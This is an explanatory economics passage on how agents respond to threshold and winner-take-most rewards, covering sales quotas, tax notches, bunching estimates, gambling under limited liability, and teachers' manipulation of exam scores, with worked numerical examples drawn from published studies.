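# Threshold and winner-take-most rewards: how optimising agents respond

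## How a threshold or a top prize changes the best choice

Under threshold and winner-take-most rewards, a small difference in a measured result can make a large difference in what somebody receives. A shop assistant who falls one jacket short of the monthly quota gets no bonus. In a competition where most of the prize goes to the winner, the second-best entry may be almost as good as the best and still earn very little. Firms, schools, tax authorities, sports leagues and companies that train and test AI models all use such schemes. Economists who study them mostly want to know what people do once they understand how the reward works, because people often respond in ways other than working harder.

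The *designer* sets the reward, and the *agent* responds to it. The agent may be a worker, a team, a firm, or a computer program in training. The designer's goal (a well-taught class, a healthy business) is usually hard to measure, so the designer rewards a *proxy score*, such as test marks or quarterly sales. An agent who raises the reward without a matching gain in what the designer wants is *gaming* the scheme. A *threshold*, also called a cut-off, a line or a pass mark, is a score or rank at which the reward changes abruptly. The jump in payoff there is the *cliff*.

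One Chinese menswear company's pay scheme has both a cliff, where pay jumps, and changes of slope, where only the commission rate rises. In *Kinks as Goals*, Kuhn and Yu (2021) studied 103 of the company's shops, where staff earn commission on their shop's total monthly sales. When a shop reaches its monthly target, each team member receives a lump sum of about $19, or 3.5 per cent of average monthly pay, and the commission rate on further sales also rises. At 1.3 and 1.6 times the target, the commission rate rises again, but there is no lump sum.

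Tax economists call the cliff a notch and the change of slope a kink. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013), a review of notches in tax law, gives the example of an American credit for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 got back half of the first $2,000 they saved. With an income of $30,001, they got back a fifth. One extra dollar of income could therefore cost them $600.

An agent's *best response* is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given the reward scheme and what all the other agents do. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which every choice is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing only its own choice.

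### What one more unit of effort earns

Suppose that an agent's output is effort plus luck. Call effort *e* and measure it in the units of output that it yields on average. Luck follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The designer pays a bonus *B* if output reaches the threshold *T*, and nothing otherwise. The agent then collects whenever luck comes to at least *T* − *e*:

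expected bonus = *B* × probability that luck ≥ *T* − *e*

One more unit of effort lowers the luck that the agent needs by one unit. It changes the outcome only in the cases where luck would have landed in that narrow strip, just short of enough. For small steps, the probability of landing there is the height of the bell curve at the distance between effort and the line:

gain from one more unit of effort = *B* × *f*(*T* − *e*), where *f*(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

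With a bonus of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the formula gives these values:

| Expected output, relative to the line | Chance of the bonus | Gain from one more unit of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 20 below | 2% | 0.5 |
| 10 below | 16% | 2.4 |
| at the line | 50% | 4.0 |
| 10 above | 84% | 2.4 |
| 20 above | 98% | 0.5 |

A constant piece rate pays the same amount for every unit, so it has no such hump. The expected bonus rises by about 95 between twenty units below the line and twenty above it, and a piece rate of 2.4 would add the same amount over those forty units. So the cliff gives a stronger incentive than that piece rate within about ten units of the line, and a weaker one everywhere else.

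Whether an agent far below the line gives up depends on the total cost and gain of the effort, not just those of the next unit. Suppose each unit of effort costs the agent 3. For an agent who would land fifteen units below the line without trying, the first extra unit earns only 1.3, but later units earn more. An agent who makes any effort does best to continue until the gain from another unit has fallen back to 3, about 7.5 units above the line. Reaching that point from fifteen units below costs about 68 and adds about 71 to the expected bonus, so the effort is just worthwhile. From twenty units below, it costs about 83 and adds about 75, so the best response is to do nothing. An agent who starts eight units above the line also does nothing, because each further unit earns less than it costs. With these numbers, the best level of effort drops abruptly from about 24 units to none when the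 starting point is some seventeen units below the line. A piece rate of 4 would have made the next unit worth its cost to all three agents.

Many closely spaced thresholds have a similar effect. The American tax on cars with high fuel consumption rises in steps, one for each mile per gallon, and Slemrod puts the average step at about $800. A manufacturer has a strong reason to improve a car that is a tenth of a mile per gallon short of a lower tax, but little reason to improve one in the middle of a step. Slemrod and Sallee estimate that the steps rewarded improvement at an average of $4,720 per mile per gallon, whereas a smooth tax matched to the environmental benefit would have paid $800. They calculated that the total effect, net of what the changes cost manufacturers, was negative.

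The noisier the outcome, the larger the bonus must be to give the same incentive. At the threshold, the gain from one more unit is about 0.4 × *B*/σ, so if luck becomes twice as variable, the bonus must double to keep that gain at 4.0. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* for *Optimal Performance Targets*, a theoretical study of executive pay, reports the general result that if managers care only about their average pay, a bonus paid above a threshold can induce fully efficient effort, and the best bonus grows with risk.

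When managers dislike risk, firms in the same study's model prefer a low target to a high one. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, a target ten units below expected output gives the same marginal incentive as a target ten units above it. The manager collects the bonus 84 per cent of the time under the low target and 16 per cent under the high one. The low target therefore works as a form of insurance, and the firm gets the same effort for less money. This means that a target most people meet is not necessarily a sign of lax design.

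### When the line is a rival

In a *contest*, the reward depends on performance relative to rivals, and there is no fixed *T*. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) sets out the model that later work on contests builds on, in which workers' wages depend on their rank instead of their output.

The cliff formula also applies when two agents with the same kind of luck as before compete for a prize of 100, except that each agent's threshold is now the other's uncertain output. The gap between two noisy outputs has a standard deviation of about 14 instead of 10, so between evenly matched agents one more unit of effort earns 2.8 instead of 4.0. If one agent is twenty units ahead, the figure drops to about 1.0 for both of them, because extra effort is less likely to change who wins. Lazear and Rosen show that if everyone's ability is known in advance, a suitable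 system of handicaps lets workers of unequal ability compete efficiently in the same organisation. In the terms used here, the handicaps bring everyone back near the threshold, where extra effort earns more.

Lazear and Rosen also prove that pay by rank can produce the same efficient outcome as pay by output when workers are indifferent to risk, so a top prize does not have to distort anything. However, their proof covers agents who choose only how hard to work, and most real agents have other choices. A rival's extra effort also raises the output needed to win, so each agent's best choice depends on the other's. The outcome to look for is therefore an equilibrium, which becomes harder to find when many entrants compete for one prize.

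### Other ways over the line

In the model, the expected bonus depends on the probability that a recorded number reaches *T*. Effort is one of the things that change this probability, and it is the one the designer intended. For example, a sales team might stay late on the last evening of the month to serve one more customer.

An agent can also gamble, by making output more variable without raising its average. A football team that is a goal down with two minutes left sends its goalkeeper forward, because losing by two is no worse than losing by one. In the numerical example, an agent ten units short of the threshold has a 16 per cent chance of reaching it, and doubling the standard deviation raises that chance to 31 per cent without extra effort. An agent ten units above the threshold does better by playing safe. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels,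 2018) shows that gambling benefits the agent wherever the reward curves upward. The same logic applies to shifting output between periods.

Shifting results across the closing date does not raise the total. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003), a critique of bonuses tied to budget targets, describes a heavy-equipment maker whose managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands so that the sales would count in the right quarter. They then finished the machines in a warehouse there, at great expense.

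Manipulating the score changes the record but not the underlying performance. In Jensen's example, a firm's managers sent out fruit baskets that weighed the same as the product and booked them as sales.

Deliberate underperformance makes sense when the payoff is better below the threshold, as when a student answers badly on a placement test to get into the easier class. It can also make sense when a good result today raises tomorrow's target, which economists call the ratchet effect.

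The same agent may switch from one of these responses to another as its distance from the threshold changes. Jensen describes a common pay profile for managers: a flat salary up to about 80 per cent of the budgeted result, a lump sum at that point, a bonus that rises from there, and a cap at about 120 per cent. A manager slightly short of the threshold has reason to pull profit in from next year by booking orders early or putting off expenses. A manager with no hope of reaching it has reason to do the reverse, since the bonus is zero whether the year is poor or terrible, and taking costs now makes next year's target easier to reach. A manager near the cap also has reason to delay profit, because results above the cap earn no extra bonus this year. In the simple model an agent far below the threshold stops trying, but an agent who controls timing can gain by making the result worse.

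Jensen's remedy is to pay managers along a straight line, without jumps or bends, so that their bonuses no longer depend on where the target is set. His evidence is mostly company anecdotes, press reports and fraud cases, and he says he knows of no good estimate of the total cost. The cases show that managers do each of these things, but not how often.

### Bunching, the trace in the data

Researchers rarely see the responses themselves, only the results. The usual sign that a threshold mattered is *bunching*, which means that more results fall on the favourable side of the threshold than a smooth distribution would contain.

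Slemrod explains the pattern with a tax cliff, in an example where luck plays no part. Someone whose income would otherwise fall just above the line could work less, earn a little less, and still take home more money, so nobody who notices this should stay there. The distribution of incomes should then show a pile just below the line and a hole just above it. An ordinary increase in the tax rate also produces a pile, but no hole, because it doesn't let anyone take home more money by working less.

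Researchers measure the pile by fitting a smooth curve to the rest of the distribution and comparing the count at the line with the count that the curve predicts. Kuhn and Yu did this for 1,143 monthly results from the menswear shops and found about 30 per cent more results at the target than the curve predicted. They then looked at single days. If the teams were aiming at the target, it should matter most on the last day of the month, when they have no later chance to make up a shortfall. When the target was within reach on the last day, a larger share of teams beat it by less than $100 than on other days when it was equally close. Kuhn and Yu repeated the exercise with invented thresholds and found no significant excess at any of them. Together, these results are strong evidence that the teams were responding to the target.

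Kuhn and Yu considered three accounts of the teams' motives: they want money and leisure, they also take pride in reaching a labelled goal, or they dislike falling short of one. All three predict a shortage of results below the target and an excess at or above it, so this pattern could not be used to tell which account was right.

People who want only money and leisure should avoid stopping at points where only the commission rate rises, because anyone willing to work that hard would do better to go further and earn the higher rate on more sales. The last-day data showed bunching at these points too, which is evidence against money as the whole explanation. Kuhn and Yu conclude that the teams used the labelled levels as shared goals. The evidence is weaker at the highest level, where the monthly figures show no bunching, and all of it comes from one company in one year.

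Different conduct, as well as different motives, can produce the same pile of results just above a threshold. A seller can move a result from just below the line to just above it by serving late customers with extra care, bringing forward next month's orders or inventing invoices. Kuhn and Yu could lean towards effort as the explanation because they knew that sales in the shops they studied were almost impossible to shift from one period to another. Without such knowledge, effort may not even be the best first guess. Slemrod has proposed a ranking of how people respond to taxes, in which timing responds most, accounting next, and real behaviour such as work and saving least. He considers much of the evidence broadly consistent with this ranking, and thinks some of the bunching at tax thresholds is probably income that taxpayers moved from one year to another. Distinguishing these responses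 takes evidence beyond the pile itself. A dip in the following period would point to shifted timing, and an independent measure of output could expose manipulation.

Agents may be responding to a threshold even if their results don't bunch there, because gambling can spread results out. Other agents notice a cliff but can't adjust their results. *Frictions and taxpayer responses* (2020), which follows British taxpayers over forty years, finds that company owner-managers and the self-employed bunch where the tax rate rises, while people with only employment income do not. At the cliffs in the British schedule, fewer than a quarter of employees bunched even where doing so would have given them both more money and more free time. Most employees can't easily choose their exact hours or pay. Bunching depends on how much control agents have over their score as well as on the size of the reward,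 so an agent with very fine control may bunch at a cliff where others don't.

### Why designers draw lines anyway

Designers keep using thresholds partly because people understand them. Managers at the menswear company told Kuhn and Yu that the target was a simple and effective way to tell each shop what they expected of it, when customer traffic varied enormously between shops and months. Slemrod suspects that tax thresholds persist partly because they catch people's attention, although he found little evidence on whether they do so better than smooth schedules.

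Thresholds also save money. In the numerical example with *T* at 100, an agent whose expected output is 100 collects 50 on average from the cliff, while a piece rate with the same incentive at that point would cost 400 because it pays for every unit, including those the agent would have produced anyway. The designer could recover the difference by lowering the base salary, but only if the agent can afford to accept the cut. Slemrod notes that Blinder and Rosen make a similar argument about charity, where a subsidy that starts only above a certain level of giving spends less on gifts that people would have made without it.

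Running costs also matter, because a tax authority can't set and police a separate rate for every product. It sorts products into a few groups instead, which creates a threshold at the edge of each group. Thresholds also affect who disputes a result. Slemrod compares number grades, where every student has a reason to argue for another mark, with letter grades, where only students near a boundary do, and they argue harder.

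Some thresholds have no smooth alternative. A small business follows either the simplified rules for value added tax or the full ones, and Slemrod finds it difficult to imagine a gradual scale between them. A school either admits an applicant or turns the applicant away, so however fine-grained the score behind the decision is, the answer has to change somewhere along it. A designer can still choose where the threshold goes, how much depends on it and how easily an agent can alter the score.

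## Sales quotas and year-end bonuses

A *quota* is a sales target that a firm sets for a salesperson, a team or a manager, usually for a month, a quarter or a year. Most firms tie pay to meeting it. Kuhn and Yu cite surveys, the latest from 2000, in which 89 per cent of firms set sales quotas, more than 70 per cent paid their salespeople bonuses, and 53 per cent of sales pay plans had commission rates that rose with sales.

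A *quota bonus* is a lump sum for reaching the quota, so it creates a cliff. An *accelerator* raises the commission rate on sales beyond a certain level, so pay rises faster from there but doesn't jump. Many plans have both. At the menswear company in the previous section, the commission rate rose to 1.5 times the base rate at the target, then to 1.8 and 2 times at the two higher levels. A Fortune 500 maker of office machines paid three quarterly bonuses, a full-year bonus worth almost as much as the other three together, and a higher commission rate on sales beyond the annual quota. These incentives made up about half of its salespeople's pay, and salary the rest.

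In interviews for *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, Benson (2013) asked people who design sales pay plans why they use quotas. One reason was that some account managers have customers who renew almost automatically, and a quota lets the firm concentrate pay on the sales that take effort. Firms also use quotas to tell salespeople the minimum they will accept, because each salesperson occupies a territory and uses up leads that a better one could have had. The designers also believed that a target makes people try harder than the money alone would.

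### Discounts before the deadline

In *Fiscal Year Ends And Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, Oyer (1998) found that manufacturing firms' sales were higher at the end of the financial year, and lower at the beginning, than in the middle. This would be expected if quotas pull sales towards a deadline. Firms in the same industry end their financial years in different months, so he could separate the effect of the deadline from that of the season. In an earlier working paper, *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, he reported that average prices in many industries were also substantially lower towards the year end, but that the price cuts could not explain the whole rise in sales.

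Oyer had to infer the incentives because company accounts don't show how firms pay their salespeople. Harder work, early orders and discounts could all have contributed to the pattern, as could executives' own annual bonuses.

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied one leading vendor of business software, where commission rates rose as a salesperson sold more in a quarter. To illustrate the temptation with invented figures, suppose the commission is 5 per cent on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10 per cent on anything above that. Two deals of $1 million earn the salesperson $100,000 if they close in separate quarters and $150,000 if they close in the same one. If a 10 per cent discount persuades the second customer to sign early, the salesperson still earns $140,000. The firm receives $100,000 less for the deal and pays $40,000 more in commission.

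Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in the quarters when closing a deal paid them more. He estimates that this mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of revenue. He checked whether the vendor was simply charging different customers different prices, but this did not explain the result. The loss was so large because the salespeople had some control over the price and the vendor paid for the discounts.

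### More work or earlier orders

If salespeople only brought orders forward to meet a deadline, sales the next month should be correspondingly low. This can be checked in the office-machine maker's records, which contain the monthly revenue and quotas of 2,570 salespeople between 1999 and 2001.

Averages for whole sales forces can mislead if the comparison leaves out some bonus deadlines. When it accounts for both quarterly and year-end bonuses, the January dip in revenue is only 41 per cent of the December rise, and there is no clear dip after the quarterly bonuses. When it accounts only for the year end, December looks slightly better than an ordinary month and January much worse, as if salespeople had only changed the timing of orders. This happens because the "ordinary" months then include March, June and September, when quarterly bonuses raised revenue.

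Averages can also hide changes in timing, because some salespeople may bring orders forward while colleagues who have already made their quota delay theirs. Comparing each person's revenue with their own usual level, according to how far they were from the quota, is therefore better. On this measure, revenue rose by about $62,000 per person in the last month of the year and fell by about $6,000 the month after. If the fall came from orders brought forward, they would explain about a tenth of the rise, but the fall was small enough to be chance. Salespeople with little hope of reaching the quota did not sell more, which fits the basic cliff model.

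Customers may have limited how much salespeople could move orders. The company also sold through outside dealers, who had no quarterly bonuses, yet the dealers' sales also peaked at the end of each quarter. Many buyers may have had money left in their budgets then, and a salesperson who asked them to wait risked losing the sale. This is fairly good evidence that the bonuses produced extra work at this firm, although the check covers only the following month and would miss orders that salespeople had pulled in from later months.

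### Managers with quotas of their own

Sales managers often have quotas too, based on the combined sales of the people under them. Benson studied 7,492 managers and their 61,092 direct subordinates at 244 firms that used the same online service to process sales pay. Among both managers and salespeople, nearly four times as many people beat a quota by less than 5 per cent as missed it by less than 5 per cent.

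Managers can reach a quota in ways their subordinates can't, because they influence who keeps a job and how high each person's quota is. Suppose a team will finish just short unless a weak salesperson brings in a few more orders. Firing that person would lose those orders, even if a replacement would sell more next year. Lowering the person's quota could make a bonus attainable again and give them a reason to try.

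Benson compared poor performers whose sales could decide whether their manager made quota with those whose manager would make or miss it anyway. Their colleagues' sales largely determined which group they fell into, so the comparison did not depend only on their own merits. He estimates that managers' interest in their own quotas explains 13 to 15 per cent of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

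Firms could make these decisions centrally, since they can see the sales figures. Benson argues that firms leave the decisions to managers because managers can better tell a weak salesperson from an unlucky one. Firms that rely on this knowledge then have to accept some self-serving decisions. He did not try to estimate whether the quotas' benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

### A Chinese insurer raises the stakes

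Freeman, Huang and Li (2021), in *Non-linear Incentives, Worker Productivity, and Firm Profits*, compared the gains with the costs at a large Chinese insurance company. New agents earned commission plus a monthly lump sum that depended on the highest threshold they reached. On 1 January 2015, the company raised the thresholds and the bonuses, and extended the scheme from an agent's first nine months to the first twelve. Neither the agents nor their branch managers knew in advance when the change would come or what it would be.

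For agents in their first three months, the old and new rules gave these totals, in yuan:

| Life insurance commission in the month | Total pay, old rules | Total pay, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 900 | 400 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 3,200 | 4,800 | 4,700 |
| 4,000 | 5,600 | 6,200 |
| 8,000 | 9,600 | 11,500 |

An agent who kept selling just enough to reach one of the old thresholds would have earned less than before, but one who sold enough to reach the next new threshold would have earned more.

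Freeman and colleagues used records from the company's largest branch, which had about 20,000 agents. They compared agents in their first year with agents in months 13 to 18, whom neither version of the scheme covered. In the three months after the reform, life insurance commission rose by 38.5 per cent among the newest recruits and by 53.7 per cent among agents near the end of their first year, but hardly changed in the comparison group. Commission did not jump similarly in January 2014, so the new calendar year is an unlikely explanation.

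The agents also gamed the new rules. Before the reform their monthly commissions bunched just above 400 yuan, and afterwards just above 500. They sold less of the insurance that earned no bonus, and they signed up more customers who later withdrew or whom the company rejected. In their summary for VoxEU, the researchers estimated that lost sales of other products offset about 10 per cent of the increase in life insurance sales, and that sales lost because customers failed the company's health conditions offset about another 25 per cent, leaving roughly 65 per cent. By their rough calculation, the company received 63 per cent of the total return from the new scheme and the agents received the rest.

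Turnover also fell, by about 2.2 percentage points, which Freeman and colleagues interpret as a sign that the higher pay more than made up for any extra strain. This evidence is weaker because it compares people who joined in early 2015 with people who joined in early 2013, and the company had also revised its staff rules in April 2013.

The sales figures are strong evidence that larger bonuses paid off at this company, at least over a few months. They don't show that thresholds are better than a straight commission, because both versions of the scheme had thresholds. The company also had protections that the software vendor lacked. It fixed the price of each policy, so agents couldn't offer discounts to win sales, and a screening department could cancel contracts with unsuitable customers.

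### How gambling turns a cliff into a slope

Barron and colleagues ask which pay plan a firm should choose when an agent can gamble with the result. A fund manager, for instance, may know by November roughly how the year is going and still have time to buy riskier shares. Their model has four steps:

1. The firm announces what it will pay for each level of output. Pay can't fall below a fixed minimum, a condition that economists call *limited liability*.
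2. The agent chooses how hard to work. Effort and luck produce an interim output, which the firm doesn't see.
3. The agent can keep this output or exchange it, at no cost, for any gamble with the same average.
4. The firm sees the final output and pays for it.

Suppose a plan pays 100 for an output of 10 or more and nothing below that, and output can't fall below 0. An agent with an interim output of 6 would get nothing by stopping, but could take a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Average output is still 6, but expected pay rises from 0 to 60. With a similar gamble, an agent at 3 can reach 10 with probability 0.3, for an expected pay of 30. Each unit of interim output up to 10 therefore adds 10 to expected pay and further units add nothing, so the bonus the firm intended as a cliff works like a piece rate capped at 100.

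The same construction works for any pay plan. A plan is *concave* if pay never becomes steeper as output rises, and *convex* if it never becomes flatter. The *concave closure* of a plan is the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. On a graph, it looks like a string stretched tightly over the top of the pay schedule. In symbols, if *s*(*y*) is the pay for output *y*, the closure at interim output *x* is:

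*s*ᶜ(*x*) = the highest value of (1 − *p*) × *s*(*w*) + *p* × *s*(*z*), where (1 − *p*) × *w* + *p* × *z* = *x*

Here *w* and *z* are the two results of the gamble and *p* is the probability of getting *z*. The agent can always earn the closure on average by choosing the right gamble, but can't earn more, because no gamble over points on or below a concave curve has an average above the curve. The agent gains by gambling wherever the plan lies below its closure.

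Gambling becomes more attractive the lower output can fall. If output could fall to −10, an agent at 6 could gamble between −10 and 10, win with probability 0.8 and expect 80. Even an agent who had produced nothing would expect 50. In the model, as the worst possible loss grows without limit, motivating the agent without encouraging gambling becomes so expensive that the best effort level for the firm to target falls towards zero.

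### Why the best plan is then a straight line

The firm could offer the concave closure openly. In the example, it would announce a rate of 10 per unit up to a total of 100. The agent would expect the same pay from every interim output as before, so effort would not change, and the agent would gain nothing by gambling. If either side dislikes risk, the firm does strictly better this way. Barron and colleagues can therefore limit their search to concave plans, a restriction they call the *no-gaming constraint*.

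Without this constraint, a firm would often prefer a very convex plan. When pay can't fall below a minimum and the agent cares only about average pay, the cheapest way to motivate effort is to pay only for the highest outputs, because they are the best evidence that the agent worked hard.

The following example shows how the two pressures combine. Suppose an agent's output can be 0, 10 or 20. The probabilities are 40, 40 and 20 per cent with low effort, and 20, 40 and 40 per cent with high effort.

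| Pay for an output of 0, 10 and 20 | Expected pay, low effort | Expected pay, high effort | Gain from high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 100, 100 (bonus at 10) | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 0, 67, 133 (straight line) | 53 | 80 | 27 |
| 0, 0, 200, if the agent can't gamble | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 0, 0, 200, if the agent can gamble | 80 | 120 | 40 |

The bonus for producing 10 and the straight-line pay scheme cost the same when the agent works hard. The straight line gives a stronger incentive because it moves some of the pay from the middling output to the high one. A single prize for producing 20 would be better still if the agent couldn't gamble. But an agent who has produced 10 can gamble on an even chance of ending with 0 or 20, for an expected payment of 100, so the prize costs the same and gives the same incentive as a piece rate of 10.

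The proof generalises the comparison between the first two rows. For every concave plan, there is a straight line that starts from the same lowest payment and is worth as much to the agent. Compared with a plan that bends, the line shifts pay from low outputs to high ones, which encourages at least as much effort. It also suits a firm that dislikes risk, because the firm pays more when it does well and less when it does badly. The firm can't shift pay any further towards the best results without encouraging the agent to gamble.

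The result depends on attitudes to risk. A risk-averse agent judges a gamble by the utility of each payment, so the no-gaming constraint applies to utility instead of money. Barron and colleagues show that the constraint may then matter at only some outputs, and that the best pay plan may flatten out at high outputs.

If both sides are risk-neutral, a cliff does no harm in this model, because any plan with the same concave closure gives each side the same average payoff. However, gambles in the model leave average output unchanged, while real gambles may reduce it. For example, an executive who cuts maintenance to meet an earnings target may cause a much larger loss later.

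### Moving sales and paying to gamble

Shifting sales between months follows the same mathematics as gambling. Suppose a salesperson sells an average of 6 units a month and receives a bonus of 100 for any month with at least 10. Over five months, the salesperson would earn no bonus by recording the 30 units evenly, but would earn 300, or 60 a month, by recording 10 units in each of three months and none in the other two. The share of months that reach the threshold corresponds to the probability of winning a gamble.

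Barron and colleagues prove that, when neither side minds risk, the firm faces the same problem in both settings, so a linear pay plan is again optimal. The equivalence requires the firm to apply the same pay rule throughout the period. If the firm paid only for the total at the end, the salesperson would have no reason to move sales around within the period.

The software vendor's salespeople crowded deals into fewer quarters under accelerating commissions, much as the model predicts. In the model, moving a sale is free, but the vendor lost money on every discount.

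Gambling may also take effort or cause worry. Suppose this reduces the agent's payoff by 3 for each unit of variance, which is the average squared distance of the results from their mean. With a bonus of 100 at an output of 10, an agent at 4 no longer gambles, because any gamble that might reach 10 would reduce its payoff by more than the bonus it could expect to gain. An agent at 9 still gambles, because an even gamble between 8 and 10 has a variance of 1, so it reduces the payoff by 3 and brings in 50 on average.

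Barron and colleagues show that when gambling is costly in this way, the best plan is convex. It is a straight line plus a curve that matches the cost of risk, and it approaches a straight line as that cost falls. This gives some support to commission rates that rise gradually with sales. It doesn't justify a sudden jump in pay, because an agent close enough to the jump can always find a small gamble worth its cost.

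### The argument over lump sums

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made the best-known argument for linear pay in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987). In their model, an agent works over a period of time and sees the results build up. A quota would weaken the agent's incentive after a very good or very bad start, while a constant commission rate keeps it the same throughout.

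Robert Innes's 1990 work on limited liability points towards paying only for the best results, because high outputs are the strongest evidence of effort. Oyer later argued for quotas in *A Theory of Sales Quotas with Limited Liability and Rent Sharing* (2000). Limited liability matters in both because it stops the firm from offering a generous piece rate and then recovering the cost by charging the agent for the job.

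*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a newer case for lump sums in a different line of work. An engineer at an online company proposes a product feature, and the company launches it if a trial on real users shows a large enough improvement. Trial results are noisy, and with a common pass mark, 2.5 per cent of features with no effect pass by chance. With a bonus of $10,000 per launch, testing such a feature would earn the engineer $250 on average, which would justify up to $250 of effort.

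The company could instead give the engineer a share of the feature's long-run value, but this can also reward tests that aren't worth running. Limited liability means that the company can't charge an engineer for the full damage from a harmful feature that passed by luck, so the engineer shares fully in the gains but only partly in the losses. If the engineer bore the same share of losses as of gains, they would want to run exactly the tests that were worth their total cost.

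Liu and colleagues model a feature whose value is either a default that the company and the engineer both know or another value that only the engineer knows. They look for the mix of launch bonus and value sharing that guarantees the company the largest fraction of what it could earn if it knew everything the engineer knows. If the default value is zero, the best plan is a launch bonus alone, whatever the limit on the engineer's liability. The company sets the bonus so that the engineer just breaks even on a feature that is barely worth testing. For slightly better features, the expected bonus rises only because a launch becomes more likely. A share of the value would also rise with the value itself, leaving the company less of the gain.

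If the default value is high enough, the best plan may combine the two or use value sharing alone. When the engineer's liability is also very limited, no plan of this kind guarantees the company any positive fraction. Even in the favourable case, the company has to know the cost of testing and the amount of noise to set the right bonus. If the bonus is too large, the engineer will again test worthless features.

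These results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what the agent can do besides choosing effort once. In the work that favours lump sums, the agent makes a single choice and can't influence luck. In Liu and colleagues' model, the engineer decides only whether to run one test, and the company fixes both the pass mark and the noise. By contrast, Holmström and Milgrom's agent can respond to results along the way, and Barron and colleagues' agent can add risk or move output between periods. An engineer who could repeat a failed test until it passed would be much more like these last two agents, and a launch bonus would probably work less well.

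The sales evidence fits this division reasonably well, although it comes from a few firms that also differed in other ways. Bonuses worked best where salespeople had little control over price or timing, as at the office-machine maker and the insurer. At the software vendor, where salespeople could offer discounts, the costly gaming came from accelerating commissions, not lump-sum bonuses. A firm can therefore keep its quotas and restrict the ways of gaming them. Benson reports that some firms limit managers' decisions about prices, staff and incentives, and require superiors or a central sales office to review larger ones.

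## School tests with a pass mark

A school judged on its pass rate has a threshold for every pupil, whereas a salesperson usually has one quota to reach. Under the American No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, states had to test pupils in reading and mathematics and judge schools largely by the share who reached a level called proficient. A school's result improved when a pupil moved from just below that level to just above it, but not when a very weak pupil made equal progress and still fell short.

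### Ten hours for three pupils

Suppose a teacher has ten hours of extra tuition to divide among three pupils. The first four hours with any pupil raise that pupil's expected score by three marks each, and later hours raise it by one mark each. Luck on the day has a standard deviation of five marks. Before any tuition, Ana's expected score is 30 marks below the pass mark, Ben's is 6 below and Cara's is 10 above. The teacher's best division of the time depends on what the school pays for:

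| | Before tuition | Paid by number of passes | Paid by average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 below | 0 hours | 4 hours |
| Ben | 6 below | 9 hours | 3 hours |
| Cara | 10 above | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Average gain in marks | – | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Expected number of passes | 1.09 | 1.98 | 1.73 |

When passes count, Ana gets nothing, because even all ten hours would leave her with less than a 1 per cent chance of passing. Ben's first four hours raise his chance from 12 to 88 per cent. The next five raise it only to 99 per cent, but that is still worth more to the teacher than giving those hours to Ana. If the pass mark rose by 16 marks, Cara would be just below it and would get all ten hours.

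When the reward depends on average gain, the teacher does best to give no pupil more than four hours, and the table shows one such division. But this reward favours pupils who learn quickly. If Ana gained half as much from each hour as the others, the teacher would still give her two hours, but Ben and Cara would get four each.

Neal and Schanzenbach's *Left Behind by Design* (2010) models how a school divides extra attention among its pupils. In the model, a pupil's score depends on ability, teaching and luck, and the school gives extra attention to the pupils whose chance of passing it would raise most. Pupils far below the pass mark therefore get no extra help, and raising the pass mark shifts attention to more able pupils.

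Neal and Schanzenbach looked for this pattern in Chicago's public schools. Fifth graders there took the same state test in 2001, when little depended on it, and in 2002, when it counted under the new law. They compared pupils from the two years who had scored similarly in third grade, and made a similar comparison for the district's 1996 reforms. After both changes, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. The evidence for the strongest pupils was mixed. The required standard also differed between grades and years, and the pattern of gains suggested that teachers shifted their attention as it changed.

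Something else could have changed in Chicago between one year and the next, but a general improvement would probably have helped the weakest pupils too. A more serious weakness is that the study had data on scores but not on lessons, so the higher scores could have come from better teaching, drilling for the test or cheating. Earlier work by Jacob and Levitt had found manipulated scores in roughly 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms, and had found that small changes in incentives strongly affected how often manipulation happened.

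### Moving a score from 63 to 67

Teachers who mark their own school's papers can raise a failing score to a pass after the test. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied this in New York's Regents exams, which pupils must pass to graduate from high school. Their main data cover 1.6 million exams that about 515,000 New York City pupils took from the 2003–04 to the 2009–10 school year.

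Scores ran from 0 to 100. A pupil needed 65 in each of five core subjects for a Regents diploma. At first, 55 was enough for a lower diploma, which the state later phased out. In mathematics and science, the state required a second marking of any paper that scored between 60 and 64, and principals could order the same for papers between 50 and 54. Graders therefore knew which pupils were a few marks short.

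In English, one more point on an essay typically added four marks to the final score, so a grader could turn a 63 into a 67 by judging a single essay a little more kindly. Pupils couldn't have aimed for these scores, because only graders saw the chart that converted raw points into final marks.

To measure how often this happened, Dee and colleagues compared the scores with a smooth curve, much as Kuhn and Yu did with monthly sales. They left out the scores that graders might have changed and fitted the curve to the others:

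expected share of papers at score *s* = π₀ + π₁*s* + π₂*s*² + … + π₆*s*⁶

The curve then gives the expected shares in the gap. Tax researchers usually can't say in advance where bunching begins and ends, but here the marking rules determined the range. In mathematics and science, the gap around the upper line ran from 60 to 65. In English and social studies, it ran to 67 or a little higher, because one essay point could raise a paper's score past 65.

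If graders only lifted papers over the line, the number missing below it should match the surplus at or just above it. The two were similar in size, so Dee and colleagues averaged them to reduce the error:

share manipulated = ½ × [(expected − actual, below the line) + (actual − expected, at or just above it)]

In an invented example, the curve predicts 100 papers just below the pass mark and 20 just above it, but the actual counts are 58 and 64. That leaves 42 papers missing below the mark and 44 extra above it. Averaging the two gives an estimate of 43 papers moved by graders.

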